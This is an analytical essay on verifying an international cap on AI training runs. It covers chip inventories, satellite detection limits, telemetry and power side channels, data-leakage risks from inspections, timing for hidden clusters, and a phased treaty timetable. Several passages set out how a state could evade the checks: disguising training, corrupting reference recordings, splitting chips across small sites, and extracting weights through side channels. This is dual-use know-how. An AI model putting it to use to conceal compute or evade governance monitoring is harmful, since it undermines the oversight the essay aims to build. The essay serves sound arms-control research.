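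Satellites find large data centres by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers that look unusual on such a small building. The cooling plant for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The limit comes from a single analysis, which assumed nobody was trying to hide the chips. A government that did try might conceal 10,000 or more, though Koopmanschap and Barten think it would struggle to hide 100,000.

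Inspectors could start counting chips at known sites immediately and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Proving that a declared total is complete would be harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest have Chinese owners and 3.4 million have owners elsewhere, so the leading side would also have trouble proving that its list was complete. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million, or 5 per cent of the total.

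Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. Chips already keep counts of their own activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used these counts to recognise training with 98 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 43 per cent when training was disguised most effectively. The operator also controls the software that reads the counts and could report false numbers.

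Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that would record all data entering and leaving a data centre as hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. The other side would receive only the hashes, but could later require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to anyone. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the device yet, and it would reveal nothing about undeclared sites.

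Inspectors who use their own sensors do not have to trust the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip and could tell training from other AI work and from ordinary computing with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compared a chip's current with recordings of permitted work and caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But if the operator had corrupted the recordings, the system could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Each experiment used a single chip.

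Governments could more easily install one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and found that it would catch at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs. Runs using the best disguise escaped detection over a full day in 13 per cent of cases, but in small trials that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model.

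A meter is much worse at measuring how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading could not rule out. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the chips' declared capacity, which can exceed 100 because hidden work can use a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic. It fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors had several other advantages, including the ability to re-run the declared work.

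Re-running a model to check its output is technically practical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier who knows the key settings can reproduce a model's output exactly, so an operator could not blame a mismatch on random variation. The United States and China would find it much harder to arrange a data centre for these checks that both trusted with their best models.

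### What the checks give away

Seemingly harmless records of how an AI model runs can reveal the text it processed. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each fragment of text to a few specialised parts of the model. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, took records of which parts the model had used and reconstructed 91.2 per cent of the fragments in short passages. An inspector who collected such records to check how a company used its chips could end up reading its customers' messages.

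The chips also leak information about the models they run. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, from a chip's electromagnetic signals at close range. They also detected leakage a metre away through glass, though that work was exploratory. The practicality of such theft is disputed. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) is subtitled "Power Analysis for Weight Extraction Is Harder Than You Think".

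Newer methods do not automatically solve the problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that proves what a model computed with much less computation, but the proofs can reveal internal values or parameters, and the paper leaves fixing this to future work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that keeps the sensitive material inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, and re-checks sample blocks of training there. Both governments would have to trust the processor's maker.

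A cruder instrument may be the better choice. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their method worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. The simulated building meter needed only two a second, and a meter that slow probably reveals far less about a model than a fast probe beside the chip. The X-ray device at Votkinsk worked on the same principle.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

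Suppose the largest training run takes 90 days on all declared compute. A hidden cluster with 5 per cent as much compute would need 90 ÷ 0.05 = 1,800 days, or almost five years, for the same run. But developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so a cheating state could finish sooner by waiting to start. If efficiency triples each year, a run that starts after a year takes only 600 days and ends on day 965.

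| Start of the hidden run | Length if efficiency triples each year | Finish | Length if efficiency rises sixfold | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1,800 days | Day 1,800 | 1,800 days | Day 1,800 |
| After 12 months | 600 days | Day 965 | 300 days | Day 665 |
| After 15 months | 456 days | Day 912 | 192 days | Day 648 |
| After 18 months | 346 days | Day 894 | 122 days | Day 670 |
| After 24 months | 200 days | Day 930 | 50 days | Day 780 |

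A run started on day 0 would take 1,800 days, and each year of waiting cuts that to a third, so a run that starts on day t finishes on day t + 1,800 × 3^(−t/365). The run finishes earliest if it starts when one more day of waiting would shorten it by exactly one day. That happens on about day 561, when the run would take 365 ÷ ln 3 = 332 days and finish on about day 890. If progress is sixfold a year, the best run takes 365 ÷ ln 6 = 204 days and finishes on about day 650.

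Better methods therefore halve the time needed to finish, and they shorten the time the hidden chips spend running by even more. Annual inspections could miss a 332-day run entirely. Quarterly searches would fall within that run at least three times, and within a 204-day run at least twice. If each search had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, three searches would have a 66 per cent chance of catching the longer run, and two would have a 51 per cent chance of catching the shorter one. The real chances would be lower, because a site that went undetected in one search would probably go undetected in the next.

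Before a forbidden run starts, the chips for it may be idle and give off no heat for satellites to detect, but an inventory could still show that they were missing. Counting chips is therefore worthwhile from the beginning of an agreement, even if nobody expects such a run for years.

The 5 per cent figure is close to the share of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for. A million H100 chips would draw about 1,000 megawatts, so a government hiding that many would have to spread them over about a hundred sites to stay near the limit of detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. A cheat might not need separate sites at all, since even in the best case for inspectors, a power meter might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 5.9 per cent of declared capacity.

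The example understates the risk because companies do not use all the world's declared compute for a single run. If the largest run used only a tenth of it, the same hidden cluster could match that run in 180 days, and its operators would have no reason to wait. The hidden cluster's size matters relative to the run being copied, so even a small share of the world's chips may be enough.

### An illustrative timetable

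No government has proposed the timetable below, and its dates and numbers are only examples. The cap applies to the number of operations in a single training run.

| | Months 1–6: joint tests | Months 7–12: declarations | Months 13–24: high cap | From month 25: lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Engineers from both sides test the checks on public models and harmless data | Each side lists its data centres and chips, and the other compares the list with satellite images and sales records | No run may exceed three times the largest run so far, and inspectors visit every quarter under managed access | The cap falls by a quarter every three months |
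| Leading side reveals | Some of its sensor technology | Sites and chip numbers | How it uses its chips | The same, at smaller sites too |
| Lagging side reveals | Some of its sensor technology | Sites, chip numbers and how far its own chip industry has come | How it uses its chips | The same, at smaller sites too |
| Leading side gives up | Engineers' time | Secrecy about its capacity | Runs above the cap, which it would probably want first | Its lead, gradually |
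| Lagging side gives up | Engineers' time | Secrecy about its weakness | Runs above the cap | The chance to overtake with larger runs |
| What each can undo | Everything except what the engineers learned | Nothing on the lists | The cap at once, the inspectors' knowledge never | The same |
| What starts the next stage | The date, whatever the tests show | The date, with inspectors going first to any gaps in the lists | A joint panel finds no unexplained gap above 5 per cent of a side's chips | The same test before each cut |

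The tests come first because they use a public model, which gives neither side anything to steal. They resemble the confidence-building measures described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The engineers would let each other try to cheat, because Kimpson's results suggest that a system can look reliable until somebody corrupts its recordings. These attempts would also teach each side something about how to evade the checks.

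States would start making declarations before the tests succeed, because satellites and human inspectors can check most of a list without new sensors. They would list their largest sites first. These are already visible from orbit, so the lagging side would reveal little before it saw the leader's list.

The high cap can start with imperfect checks because, as Wiesner argued about missiles in 1960, a small violation matters less while both sides are allowed a lot. If the joint tests went well, inspectors would bring slow power meters and store hashed traffic logs at each site. Otherwise they would rely on cameras, chip counts and interviews with staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the easiest checks to start, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal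 they are.

### If the leading side stalls

If the leading side left after the declarations, the lagging side would have lost only some secrecy about its smaller sites. Both would have kept training throughout. The timetable is weakest in month 24, when the leading side has had a year of access to the other's data centres under a cap that has hardly restricted it. The leading side could then postpone the first real cut by citing an unexplained gap in the lagging side's chip inventory. It could usually find such a gap, since about 5 per cent of the world's chips might remain unaccounted for after a serious search.

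The remedy is to start lowering the cap in month 13, on a schedule fixed when the governments sign. A disputed inventory would bring extra inspections, but the cuts would continue unless the panel found a violation. The leader would have to break the agreement openly to avoid its obligations. It could still do that, as the United States did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but the lagging side would know at once and could resume training the same day.

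This change has drawbacks for the leader. The leader would accept binding cuts after only a few inspections, and a panel with equal numbers from each side might deadlock over a real violation. The panel would therefore need members from other countries, whom both governments would have to accept in advance.

### If the lagging side hides chips

A secret run is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than everyone can train openly under the cap. In month 13 the cap is three times the size of today's largest run, and if efficiency has tripled by then, a run at the cap is equivalent to nine of today's largest runs. The hidden cluster in the example would need 16,200 days to match that with today's methods. If it started at the best time, it would finish on about day 1,620, two years later than in the original example, because efficiency that triples every year takes two years to offset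 a ninefold increase.

The high cap therefore gives inspectors time to improve. If today's largest run used only a tenth of declared compute, the hidden cluster could finish on about day 860, still more than two years after the agreement begins. A cheater would have to hide the cluster through about five quarterly inspections, which start in month 13, to get a model that only equalled the legal ones.

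Finding a secret cluster helps only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a country six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which would speed up a secret effort. After two years, catching up would take 5.74 months, and the wait between quarterly inspections could use up more than half of that.

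In Gan's example, an agreement remains worthwhile to both sides for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, neither side would have reason to join. The example uses invented national payoffs and counts only the money spent on monitoring. A government that also feared for its secrets would leave the agreement sooner. Still, the example suggests that six months of joint tests could be worthwhile if they made monitoring cheaper.

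### If new training methods overtake the limits

The timetable as first written fails this test because the cap stays the same from month 13 to month 24 while training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, by month 25 a legal run would be worth 27 of today's largest runs, and the limit would have restrained very little. The earlier start that prevents stalling also helps here. Cutting the cap by a quarter every three months would shrink it slightly more than threefold in a year, which would hold the best legal run at about nine times today's largest.

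If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a legal run would still nearly double in value annually. The panel could make the cuts steeper, but it would need to know how good the newest methods were, and those are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. It could estimate progress from published research, but that would miss any advances the leading companies hadn't published.

Lower limits also make cheating easier to hide. Suppose a training run worth forbidding now needs 100,000 chips for 90 days. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, the same run would take about 11,000 chips in two years and 3,700 in three, and Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that satellites can reliably find a site with so few. By then inspectors would have to rely on an inventory that was complete from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track new chips, because only a handful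 of companies make the most advanced processors and memory. Chips a state had hidden before the first declaration would remain a danger until they wore out.

Governments could instead try to slow improvements in methods by restricting research, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores possible ways to check such restrictions, and warns that work on verification could also guide evaders. Inspectors would have to look at experiments and ideas as well as chips, so the exposure risk would be higher than at any earlier stage. If governments refused that, a cap on compute would probably give them a few years to agree on something better.
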